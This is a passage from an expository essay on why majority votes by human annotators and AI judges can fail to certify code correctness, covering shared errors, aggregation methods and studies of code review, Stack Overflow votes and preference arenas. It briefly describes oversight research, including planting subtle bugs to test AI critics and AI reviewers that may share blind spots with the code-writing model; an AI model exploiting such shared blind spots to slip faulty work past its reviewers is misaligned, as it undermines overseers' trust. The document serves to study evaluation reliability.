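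It is worse still to estimate reliability from agreement with the crowd. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, works out exactly what such agreement measures when there are two possible labels. Let β be the share of items that a voter gets wrong, δ the share that the consensus gets wrong, and s the share that both get wrong. The voter then disagrees with the consensus on a share

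D = β + δ − 2s

of the items. Mistakes that the voter makes alone count in full, but those shared with the consensus are subtracted. Suppose the consensus is wrong about the 20% of programs with hidden bugs. An annotator who makes just the same mistakes has a disagreement of 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, and looks perfect. Another annotator catches every hidden bug but misjudges a different 10% of the programs. That annotator is right 90% of the time instead of 80%, yet disagrees with the consensus on 30% of the programs and looks much worse.

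Nikolaou's voters are trained classifiers, but the formula holds for any voter's labels, including people's, because it follows from counting which items each voter gets wrong.

*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling texts with eleven language models, estimates each model's skill by how often it matches the majority. The paper argues that this avoids circularity because all the models contribute to the consensus. But if most of them make the same mistake, the mistake becomes the majority label, and matching it raises their estimated skill.

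### Why the labels alone cannot reveal a shared error

A second pool of programs could receive exactly the same votes as the first, but with one difference in the programs themselves. The 20% that annotators approve 90% of the time would now all be correct. The annotators would then be right 86% of the time, against 70% in the first pool. Because the votes are identical, no one can distinguish the two pools from the votes alone, and Dawid and Skene's method would give the same answer for both. Statisticians say that the shared error is not identifiable from the labels.

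*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement between AI judges that give numerical scores can reveal only the errors they don't share. The proof treats each score as the answer's true quality plus an error, leaving aside fixed differences between judges. If one adds any amount h to the quality and subtracts h from every judge's error, the scores don't change, so neither does the disagreement between judges. This doesn't depend on the judges being AI models, so it applies equally to people who give scores. Separating quality from shared error requires either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

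Some shared errors can be detected without known answers, if the judges contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues gave language models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for instance that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on how often both models accept the false claim. Gorbett and colleagues prove that it is the best lower bound available without labels.

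However, the bound can be far too low because it misses every case in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In tests with 15 openly available models, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, while the check could establish only that at least 11% were. The check also works worst for the most consistent judges. For code, one might ask annotators whether `common` always returns a sorted list, and separately whether some input makes it return an unsorted one. Someone who wrongly believes that the function sorts its output will say yes to the first question and no to the second, giving answers that are consistent but both wrong.

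Known answers can settle whether annotators are right because they show directly what the consensus gets wrong. In the hidden-bug example, nine annotators approve about 70% of programs, and 29% of those they approve are faulty. Anyone who correctly determined which of 50 randomly chosen approved programs were faulty would find about 14, which would clearly show that the vote is unreliable even though the annotators agree strongly.

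The checks must be right too, though. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If an expert who checks the crowd wrongly rejects a good program, everyone who approved it seems to have made the same mistake. They propose using two references whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges', and suggest combining different mechanisms, such as an exact automatic check and another judge. For code, this might mean a test suite and an expert reviewer. But if neither covers empty input, their errors are related and the correction fails.

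### When agreement is good evidence

A majority vote can be right even when every annotator is biased, as long as their biases differ. Suppose each of nine annotators always misjudges a fifth of the programs, but no more than two misjudge the same program. The majority is then always right. If all nine misjudge the same fifth, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, even though each annotator is as accurate as before.

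Nikolaou proves a general bound on how often the consensus is wrong. The consensus can only be wrong on items that at least half of the voters get wrong, and the share of such items is at most twice the average voter's error rate. This bound is loose. In both of the cases just described, the average error rate is 20%, so the bound is 40%, but the consensus is wrong on 0% of items in the first case and 20% in the second. The share of items that at least half of the voters get wrong is much more informative, but finding it requires the true answers. This bound was also proved for classifiers, and it applies to people if each person's usual verdict is treated as their vote.

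Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) give a sharper condition in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, which studies how far one can trust an AI model that gives the same answer repeatedly. They used a program to draw the same data as a chart in several styles, so they knew every correct answer exactly, and asked a model the same question about each version. They found that whether agreement shows correctness depends on how widely the model's wrong answers are spread. Let L measure the spread, so that the most common wrong answer accounts for at most 1/L of all wrong answers. Any answer that makes up more than 1/L of all answers must then be correct. With L = 3, any answer given more than a third of the time is right. With L = 1, all the errors may be the same, so even complete agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right.

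A label of "correct" or "incorrect" can be wrong in only one way, so L is always 1. Approval votes on code can therefore never certify a program in this sense, even if unanimous.

Agreement between annotators would be better evidence that they are right if the question had more possible answers, such as what the program returns for a particular input, because people who make random mistakes would give many different outputs. But people who share a misconception would still agree on a wrong answer. For example, anyone who thinks that `common` sorts its result will say that it returns [1, 6, 8] when [6, 8, 1] is compared with itself.

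Khanbayov and Kurban measured L on the questions where a model's most common answer was wrong. For the three vision-language models they tested, the median was between 1.33 and 1.50, so agreement would typically have to exceed 67% to 75%, and on half of these questions it would have to be higher still. Applying the result to people assumes that annotators are random draws from one pool, and that L, which has to be measured on questions with known answers, is about the same on questions without them. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model to match its own consensus, its accuracy fell in all five runs. They think this happened because the training made the model's errors less spread out.

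Agreement is better evidence of correctness when annotators who are wrong tend to give different answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus between different language models on reasoning problems can beat process reward models, which are trained to score each step of an argument. Reasoning problems often have many possible wrong answers, so models that fail for different reasons rarely give the same one. The paper calls the chance that all the models agree on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor", and reports that no signal based on agreement can reduce it. For the nine annotators in the hidden-bug example, the floor is 7.7%, the share of all programs that are faulty but unanimously approved.

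### Modelling the dependence between annotators

Defenders of merged labels can reply that the problem lies in simple aggregation, and that better statistics can account for annotators who make the same mistakes. Two methods from 2026 do this for AI judges. One uses an Ising model to represent how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree. The other, CARE, tries to separate answer quality from other factors that influence several judges at once.

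Such methods are useful because they can stop a project from counting the same opinion nine times, but it is less clear that they can find hidden bugs. With several hundred votes on each program, a good model might detect three groups in the hidden-bug example, with approval rates of 15%, 85% and 90%. It could not identify the group with 90% approval as faulty, and the natural guess would be that those programs are the best. With nine votes per program, the model could hardly separate 85% from 90%.

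The missing information has to come from either known answers or an assumption. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) takes the second approach. It estimates how far a reference shares the judges' errors, without needing a reference free of those errors, by assuming that a single hidden factor accounts for everything the judges' errors have in common. The paper calls this assumption "load-bearing and untestable". If the judges come from at least two model families, the method can partly correct for errors shared within a family. Correcting for errors that all the judges share beyond that single factor remains an open problem.

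### Asking annotators what others will say

Another reply is that annotators know more than their votes show. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outvoted, so both groups predict a lot of yes votes. The actual share of yes votes is lower than the average prediction, which makes the correct answer, "no", surprisingly popular.

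Prelec and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no question, people will underestimate how many others choose the correct answer, unless everyone chooses it. The proof assumes a very large group of ideal reasoners who know how votes would split if each answer were true. They also prove that no method can always find the right answer from votes and confidence alone. They tested the rule of choosing whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted on 490 questions, none of which involved code. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall, with a 48% reduction on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The other subjects were skin lesions judged by dermatologists and the prices of artworks.

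The rule could work for a bug that is a well-known trap. Someone who knows that Python sets are unordered may well expect most people to forget it. But the people who miss a hidden bug cannot tell the program from a correct one, so they will make the same prediction for both. Suppose they predict 90% approval. In the hidden-bug example, actual approval is 90% for a program with a hidden bug and 85% for a correct one, so the outcome depends entirely on the dissenters:

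- **Hidden bug.** If the 10% who found the bug predict 95% approval, the average prediction is 90.5%. Approval is lower than predicted, and the rule rightly picks "faulty".
- **Correct program.** If the 15% who object by mistake predict 50% approval, the average is 84%. Approval is higher than predicted, and the rule rightly picks "correct". If they predict 60%, the average is 85.5% and the rule rejects a good program.

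Nine annotators are far too few to measure margins of a point or less. Prelec and colleagues also say that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, which may be wrong if that evidence is misleading. Nobody on the panel would notice a bug like Bloch's in binary search, so the rule would have no dissenting answers to use.

### Looking for evidence of a different kind

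A third approach is to decide when to stop collecting votes, since more of them may be useless. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a method that jointly tracks uncertainty about whether the current label is right and whether a shared bias is influencing the people or models who review it. After each review, the method chooses the option with the lowest expected cost, counting both further checks and mistakes. It can accept the label, ask for another review, get a new label, send the item to a more reliable arbiter or leave it unresolved.

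Repeated reviews can mislead when reviewers share a bias. Let w be the strength of an unbiased review, so that the log-odds of a reviewer supporting the label are +w if it is right and −w if it is wrong. A shared bias in favour of the label adds d to these log-odds. If d is greater than w, reviewers will usually support the label even when it is wrong, and a method that treats their reviews as independent will grow more certain that the label is right as reviews accumulate.

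If d is exactly 2w, a wrong label with the bias gets as much support as a right label without it, so no number of reviews can separate the two explanations. Suppose the label starts with a 60% chance of being right and the bias has a 30% chance of being present. As reviews accumulate, the estimated probability that the label is right settles at 78%. The hidden-bug example is close to this, with approval rates of 85% for correct programs and 90% for those with a hidden bug. The label is still wrong, though 78% is a much better estimate than 99.9995%.

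Fresh labels help if the bias affects them differently. The proofs apply to people as well as AI judges, as long as the bias stays constant while a label is under review and the project's team knows w, d and the starting probabilities. For human annotators, the team would have to estimate these values from programs with known answers.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 40 factual claims, with AI models as the reviewers. The models that reviewed and relabelled claims received a background text that could be misleading. The arbiter did not see this text and looked up evidence instead. For a claim about the publication date of *The Hobbit* (21 September 1937), the background text gave the wrong day, and both a reviewer and a relabelling model followed it. JABER estimated a 75.6% chance that the new, wrong label was correct. This was too low to accept, so it sent the claim to the arbiter,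 which corrected the label.

JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, but this is weak evidence that it handles bias well, because a simple fixed rule also made none. The rule was to get a fresh label and call the arbiter if the two labels disagreed. JABER cost about 30% less than the rule. The version that ignored bias made one error. The successful methods all had access to a source that had not read the misleading text.

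In simulations with two kinds of bias and even starting odds, JABER wrongly accepted 4.5% of labels when the penalty for errors was high, compared with 15.2% for the method that ignored bias. When the penalty was low, JABER wrongly accepted more labels than that method (26.4% against 22.1%) because it is designed to keep costs down. A project that wants to train a model on its labels would therefore have to set a high penalty for errors.

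Yang and colleagues also found a real case in which extra reviews did almost nothing to separate right labels from wrong ones. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test of how well AI judges match human preferences, later judgments supported right initial choices 68.8% of the time and wrong ones 68.5% of the time. On another dataset, LLMJudge, support was 17 points higher for right labels than for wrong ones. The value of another opinion therefore varies by task, and in both cases the researchers needed known answers to measure it.

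### Choosing more varied annotators

The most direct remedy is to hire annotators who make different mistakes. Suppose four of the nine annotators are replaced by specialists who catch the hidden bugs 85% of the time and are otherwise no better than the rest. The majority now catches 24% of these bugs, up from about 0.1%, and its overall accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. With a fifth specialist, it catches 59% and its accuracy reaches 91%. Varied annotators can help a lot, but in a simple vote, those who can spot the problem need to be close to a majority. If the specialists are known, it would be better to give their votes more weight on the kind of bug they are good at catching.

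Annotators with different backgrounds can still make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested the common advice to pair AI models from different families. Under one method of reading the models' internal judgments, pairing across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under a second method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, so replacing an accurate judge with a more unusual but less accurate one may not help.

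These figures are for AI models. People from different professions may well differ more than models that learned from similar text, since a security engineer and a web developer probably look for different things. But two developers from different countries may have learned Python from the same tutorial, and a project can only find out whether they overlook the same problems by giving both of them programs with known faults.

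## How well can people tell whether code is correct?

One way to test annotators is to show them two programs for the same task, one of them known to be better, and ask which they would choose. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, using CodePrefBench, a benchmark that includes 1,219 such pairs. They recruited 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience, and 43% of whom rated their Python as advanced. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority vote became the label. On average, each developer spent 7.8 minutes on a pair, so each label took 23.4 minutes of work.

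The known answers came from automatic checks. In the correctness pairs, the worse program failed an extensive set of tests. For efficiency, the researchers counted processor instructions. For security, they used a static analyser, which searches code for risky patterns without running it.

The majority scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security, which left 15% to 40% of the tasks unsolved. But each tie earned half a point, so a panel that called every pair a tie would have scored 50%. It is more informative to separate the ties from the errors:

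| Part of code quality | Majority right | Tied | Majority wrong | Right, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

When judging correctness, the developers rarely chose the wrong program, but in nearly a fifth of the pairs they could not tell which one was correct. Their efficiency labels would do more harm in training, because a fifth of them were wrong, and a project can discard ties but cannot tell which labels are wrong. When judging security, the developers usually saw no difference between a program the analyser had flagged and one it had passed. Even so, nobody reported low confidence in any category, and the developers were "very" confident more often about security than about efficiency.

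The correctness score may overstate how well developers can spot bugs. In every correctness pair, a person wrote the correct program and a language model wrote the incorrect one, so a developer who recognised the model's style could have chosen correctly without finding the bug. The security score may be too low, because a developer can reasonably think that a pattern the analyser flags is harmless in a short example.

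The main results include only the majority's scores, so they do not show whether voting helped. Leaving ties aside, three developers who are each right about 75% of the time and make independent mistakes would reach 85% by majority vote. If they always made the same mistakes, each would have to be right 85% of the time for the majority to reach 85%.

### Finding a bug without a hint

Judging a single program is harder than comparing two, because the annotator has no better version to compare it with. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied this task at OpenAI with contractors from the pool that labelled training data for ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes to review each answer.

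To obtain code with known bugs, OpenAI paid contractors to tamper with ChatGPT's answers:

1. A contractor edited a program to introduce a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug, as if they had found it in a review.
3. They checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.

In one example, the task was to make a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changed the code to `[[]] * n`, which produces n references to the same list, so adding something to one adds it to all of them.

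Other contractors then reviewed the programs and caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. They also caught fewer than CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. The paper shows the reviewers' share in a bar chart but doesn't give the exact number. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to shorter reviews, then to missing knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. Missing knowledge is likely to cause shared bias if few people in the pool know a library.

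Reviewers wrote more thorough reviews with CriticGPT's help. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's answers, contractors preferred these assisted reviews to reviews people wrote alone 60% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to those people wrote alone 63% of the time, but CriticGPT's reviews contained more invented problems than the assisted ones.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors in existing training data. They ran the critic on many ChatGPT answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

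The percentages have different bases, so they don't show that the critic revealed four times as many errors. The 24% appears to cover only answers that the critic had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, the errors found this way would also come to 6% of the total. Some reviewers may also have accepted problems that the critic had made up. The result does show that a "flawless" rating was unreliable, and that a specific criticism can change people's minds about an answer that has already passed.

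In a smaller experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming competition problem was correct, without running either. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and AI critiques did not help significantly. By generating enough solutions, the researchers could find pairs that people struggled to tell apart.

### Do reviewers miss the same bugs?

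The best evidence on whether reviewers miss the same bugs comes from experiments in which many people review the same program. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays.

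The change had two versions. One contained an SQL injection vulnerability, a well-known flaw in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command, letting an attacker alter the command. The other accepted an amount without checking its limits, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from a failure to check input, and reviewers could detect either from the code on the screen. After the first review, the researchers warned everyone that the code had a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

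The last two rows of this table are calculations of how well nine reviewers, drawn at random from people like those in the experiment, would do if they combined their first verdicts.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked amount |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found by the end, after the warning | 65 of 80 (81%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Majority of nine finds it | 83% | 3% |
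| At least one of nine finds it | 99.99% | 88% |

Majority voting would make the reviewers better at catching the SQL injection and much worse at catching the unchecked amount. This is the hidden-bug problem again, with detection rates measured on real people. If one objection were enough to reject a program, three reviewers would have a 95% chance of catching the SQL injection, but it would take thirteen to have the same chance of catching the unchecked amount. That many reviewers would also raise many false alarms.

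People's responses to the warning help explain why they had missed the flaws. After the warning, 46% of those who had missed the SQL injection found it, and several said they had been looking for ordinary bugs the first time. Better instructions can correct this kind of inattention. Only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked amount found it after the warning. Some of the others said they lacked the knowledge, and some mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

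*Less is More* (2022), a similar experiment, also found that instructions matter. Participants found one planted vulnerability 37% of the time and the other 53% of the time, and telling them to look for security problems made a significant difference to both rates. A labelling project that asks only whether code is "correct" may therefore lead its annotators to miss the same problems.

Braz and colleagues also planted an ordinary bug in the handling of an unusual case, and 76 of the 146 reviewers found it. Those who did were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability, once the analysis accounted for experience and other differences. Honeypot questions with one kind of bug may therefore poorly predict how well a reviewer finds another kind. Reviewers did better if they often reviewed code or thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own.

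Hiring experienced people does not fully solve the problem. When 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none of them found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

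Field data conflict on whether code with more reviewers is more secure. Braz and colleagues cite several studies that link more reviewers with more secure software, but in the Chromium browser project, files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after accounting for file size. Teams may assign extra reviewers to riskier code, which would produce this pattern even if every reviewer helped. Chromium files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of security fixes.

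### What large crowds vote for

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers, offers a test of merged votes on a much larger scale. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) collected 1,429 answers about Java security, checked the code by hand against a list of known weaknesses, and classed 45% of the answers as insecure.

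In Fischer and colleagues' data, an answer's score was almost no help in judging whether it was secure. They conclude that insecure answers receive higher scores, and the insecure answers did average 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. But their statistical test, which compares how the two groups rank, found no sign of a difference (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably raised the average. The green tick that askers use to accept an answer was also almost no help, since they had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones.

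The largest group of insecure answers was 32 near-copies of code that accepts any security certificate, which disables the check that a program is talking to the right server. Askers accepted 13 of them. One answer warned against using the code in a real product and six had a comment about the danger, but the other 25 had no warning. Voters had a reason to like this code, because it is short and makes the connection error go away. Their votes may have been quite accurate about whether it solved the immediate problem.

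*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) similarly suggests that voters mostly consider code useful if it works. It found that insecure answers with a security warning scored higher than those without one.

The site is an imperfect model of paid annotation. Voters can see the current score, so they do not vote independently. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites evidence that a higher score makes people more likely to choose a piece of code. The standard also changes after people have voted. Many of the oldest insecure answers relied on methods that researchers showed to be broken only in 2011 or 2012, so upvoting one in 2009 was not a mistake by the standards of the time. The code changes as well. When *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) repeated an earlier study on newer data, the number of snippets open to code injection had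 risen from 2,319 to 5,734, while the number with insecure connections had fallen from 624 to 276.

Votes sometimes do carry information about other parts of quality. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (Mignard, Costiou and Etien, 2026) cites a study of Stack Overflow in which Python code that broke fewer coding rules tended to get more upvotes. But in the paper's own study of 265,363 notebooks (documents that combine code and text) from the data science competition site Kaggle, the number of upvotes did not indicate how many coding rules a notebook broke or how well its model performed on data that the competitors had not seen.

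These results show that a large number of votes can be uninformative about a part of quality that voters are not thinking about. Nobody asked these voters to check for security or predict a competition score, so we cannot tell from the results whether they would have failed if asked.

### Does running the code help?

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BigCodeArena* that people need to see code run before they can judge it reliably, and they built a public voting site on that principle. A user enters a request, and two anonymous models each write a program. The site runs both programs and shows the results only when both are ready, so that a faster model gains no advantage. The user can try the resulting web page or game, edit the code and run it again. They then vote for one of the programs, call a tie or reject both.

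Over five months, the site collected 14,123 conversations involving ten models. Zhuo and colleagues dropped conversations that had fewer than two exchanges or in which no code had run, leaving 4,731 votes. Fifteen volunteer experts with detailed guidelines took part alongside the general public.

The paper gives the example of two photo gallery websites whose code looks equally reasonable, although only one produces a good page. Its measurements, however, test AI judges. Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 models to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it. With those results, accuracy rose for 13 models, for example from 54.6% to 63.8% for GPT-4o. It fell for the other two, in one case from 57.3% to 46.8%.

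Accuracy here means agreement with people who had seen the programs run. A judge given the same information as the voters should predict their votes better, whether or not the votes are right. Showing that execution makes human votes more reliable would require a second group of voters who only read the code, and known correct answers to check both groups against. The 4,731 votes can't be used for this comparison because the researchers had removed every conversation without execution.

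Running code may still help. The CodePrefBench developers were most confident about correctness, which they attributed in their notes partly to being able to test the programs by hand. A crash or a broken page is obvious once the code runs. But `common` would have produced correct output on a few small numbers, so testing it that way might only have made the four annotators who wrongly approved it more confident. OpenAI's contractors could also run code, yet they caught fewer inserted bugs than the models did.

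### AI reviewers and longer programs

AI systems have taken on much more of the reviewing since the CriticGPT study. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that AI coding systems soon produce more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025), who had also worked on CriticGPT, reported that an AI model was reviewing every change OpenAI's developers proposed to the company's own code. More than 80% of the developers' reactions to its comments were positive, but those reactions are also human judgements and could be mistaken. The reviewer and the code-writing system were part of the same model, so they may miss the same errors.

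AI reviewers now miss very few planted bugs in short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that they accepted only 1.0% of buggy programs when asked for a simple verdict. Given 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, they would reject 9.9 of the buggy ones and 3.3 of the 90 correct ones. If asked to explain and fix the bugs, they would still reject 9.9 of the buggy programs, but also 5.3 of the correct ones. The 1.0% is far below the share of people who missed either vulnerability in the holiday program, but the tasks were different, and nobody has shown that the same models would do as well on bugs that arise naturally.

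Giving annotators an AI review to start from may also make their mistakes more alike. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) observed 29 professional developers for more than 50 hours, reviewing programs with or without an AI-written review. Those who had one concentrated on the places it pointed to. They found more minor problems, but they didn't find more of the serious ones or save any time. If nine annotators all start from the same AI review, they are all less likely to notice a bug that it leaves out.

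All of the controlled tests with human reviewers described here used short pieces of code. The tampered answers in OpenAI's training data averaged about 400 tokens, or roughly 40 lines. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, reviewers had up to ten minutes for each file of about 77 lines. The study tested how reviewers react to a label saying that a model wrote the code, but people had written all of it, so the study cannot show whether reviewers are better or worse at finding a model's mistakes than a person's.

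Someone who reads 77 lines in ten minutes would need about 22 hours to read a program of 10,000 lines. OpenAI's contractors, who missed bugs even at their slower pace, would need about 200 hours. Annotators of long programs therefore have to choose which parts to read, and if they all choose the parts that look important, they will all skip the same code.

Length also changes which kinds of bugs matter. McAleese and colleagues point out that real bugs can spread over many lines and that their test included no multi-file programs. A change can look correct by itself and still break something in another file. Trębacz reported that OpenAI's AI reviewer did much better with access to the whole codebase than with only the proposed change. Every human annotator who sees only the change lacks the same information.

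Longer programs have the advantage that people can use them. A user may notice within minutes that a game freezes or that a page loses their data, without reading any code. The error rates from short reading tasks could be too high for faults like these. They are more likely to be too low for vulnerabilities and rare failures, which ordinary use seldom reveals.

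## What else do people's votes on code measure?

A vote that doesn't track correctness may still be useful, because the voter may have noticed that a program is faster or easier to change. But a reassuring comment may also have swayed the voter, or the voter may want something different from the others. A consensus label doesn't record which of these happened. A project should keep the information about speed, guard against misleading comments, and decide whose preferences count when they conflict.

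### Votes that reward more than working code

Votes do carry information about speed, since the panels of developers that Liu and colleagues recruited scored 74.9% on efficiency.

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for other qualities in a much larger set of votes. People who ask for code often want more than a program that runs. They may also want short lines, few branches or documentation in a particular format. The paper compiled 30 such instructions, each with a small program that checks whether code complies. Many come from Ruff, a tool that checks Python code against more than 800 rules.

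They then tested 31 models on everyday programming tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench and contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They scored each model on correctness, the share of the original problems it solved, and on instruction following, the share of cases in which it obeyed one added instruction. The researchers compared these scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. The coding ratings are based on more than 800,000 votes.

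To see how much each score mattered, they combined the two:

combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × correctness

On the everyday tasks, the combined score matched the ratings best at α = 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which compares the actual values, and at α = 0.7 by Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models. The best values for the contest problems were similar. Zhong and colleagues report that the best mixture matched the ratings better than either score alone by a clear margin. It could not have done worse, because the options included α = 0 and α = 1, which each use only one score.

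This is good evidence that the votes contain real information. The checking programs had no access to the votes, and the voters never saw the checks. If votes reflected only the voters' shared quirks, they would be unlikely to track both test results and automatic style checks. The conclusion held with and without LMArena's adjustment for answer style.

The correlation between instruction following and votes is weaker evidence about what voters care about, because better models tend to be better at everything and instruction following may partly stand in for general ability. Zhong and colleagues conclude that users value instruction following more in everyday programming and correctness more in contests, because instruction-following scores alone predicted ratings better on everyday tasks and correctness scores alone did so on contest problems. But they used the same LMArena ratings in both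 comparisons, so the difference must come from the benchmarks. On the everyday tasks, the correctness score separates models poorly. GPT-5 solved 46.5% of them, fewer than the older Qwen 2.5 Coder at 49.4%. Scores on the contest problems ranged from 22% to 85%, which gives them much more predictive power.

The ratings also average a huge number of votes, so individual slips cancel out. A consensus label from five annotators has no such protection.

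The qualities people want can also conflict. When Zhong and colleagues added five instructions to the everyday tasks, the models solved about 6% fewer problems, and 9% fewer when they received the instructions one at a time.

Another study, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeArena*, found large gaps between test results and preference. The CodeArena benchmark has 397 problems based on real users' questions, covering 44 programming languages. The 2024 preprint, *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference*, gives these scores for two pairs of models:

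| Model | Average on tests in eight languages | CodeArena win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 76.5% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-SynCoder | 78.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 69.1% |

The paper attributes this to some open models replying with bare code, while users like explanations and tidy formatting. However, GPT-4o, not users, judged whether each answer beat one from GPT-4 Turbo, so the win rates measure GPT-4o's preferences. The tests and CodeArena also use different problems, and the Qwen models may simply have given worse answers to CodeArena's.

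GPT-4o is a doubtful stand-in for users, particularly on explanations. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, compared 13 AI judges' choices between two pieces of code with those of real users. They estimated how strongly differences between the options, such as the length of the explanation, predicted the choices of people and of judges. In chats about code, people preferred shorter explanations and AI judges preferred longer ones. Even the best judges agreed with users only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than guessing would.

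People's votes also depend on what they are working on. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected over 11,000 choices from developers who picked between two suggestions while writing their own code. Their preferences varied significantly with the type of task but were similar across programming languages. Zhong and colleagues note that the resulting ranking of models had a weak or negative correlation with scores on popular correctness benchmarks.

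### Comments, familiar code and length

To test whether a surface cue sways people, researchers have to change only that cue. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) did this with comments. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false.

One of the functions was a correct version of `common`. A wrong assertion compared the function's output with a list that could contain repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares this with [1, 1] and raises an error.

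The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but also approved 51% of the wrong ones. They were about equally confident about both kinds. When ten other developers explained their thinking aloud, they often compared an assertion with the function's description part by part. A wrong assertion can pass that check if each part sounds right, and everyone who checks this way is likely to miss the same error.

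Some assertions had an accurate comment, some had an inaccurate one and some had none. Overall, comments did not make the programmers more accurate. Programmers may even have been less accurate with inaccurate comments than with accurate ones, with an odds ratio of 0.58. If they were right 62% of the time with an accurate comment, they would be right about 49% of the time with an inaccurate one. This result is close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.037). There is stronger evidence that inaccurate comments made programmers more confident than no comment at all (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

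People also judge code by how familiar it looks. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) compared different ways of writing code with the same meaning, using a language model to measure how familiar each one looked. In a controlled experiment, readers tended to prefer the familiar forms. This preference is reasonable when judging readability, but it could mislead people about correctness, because language models are trained to produce likely text, so even their faulty programs will tend to look familiar.

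Length could matter if people judge a whole by the average of its parts. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied summaries of news and other texts. A summary should count as faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. Five AI models judged each sentence, and the paper compared their judgements with people's labels for whole summaries. On two of the four benchmarks, people's labels matched the average of the sentence judgements better than they matched the every-sentence rule, whichever model did the judging. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

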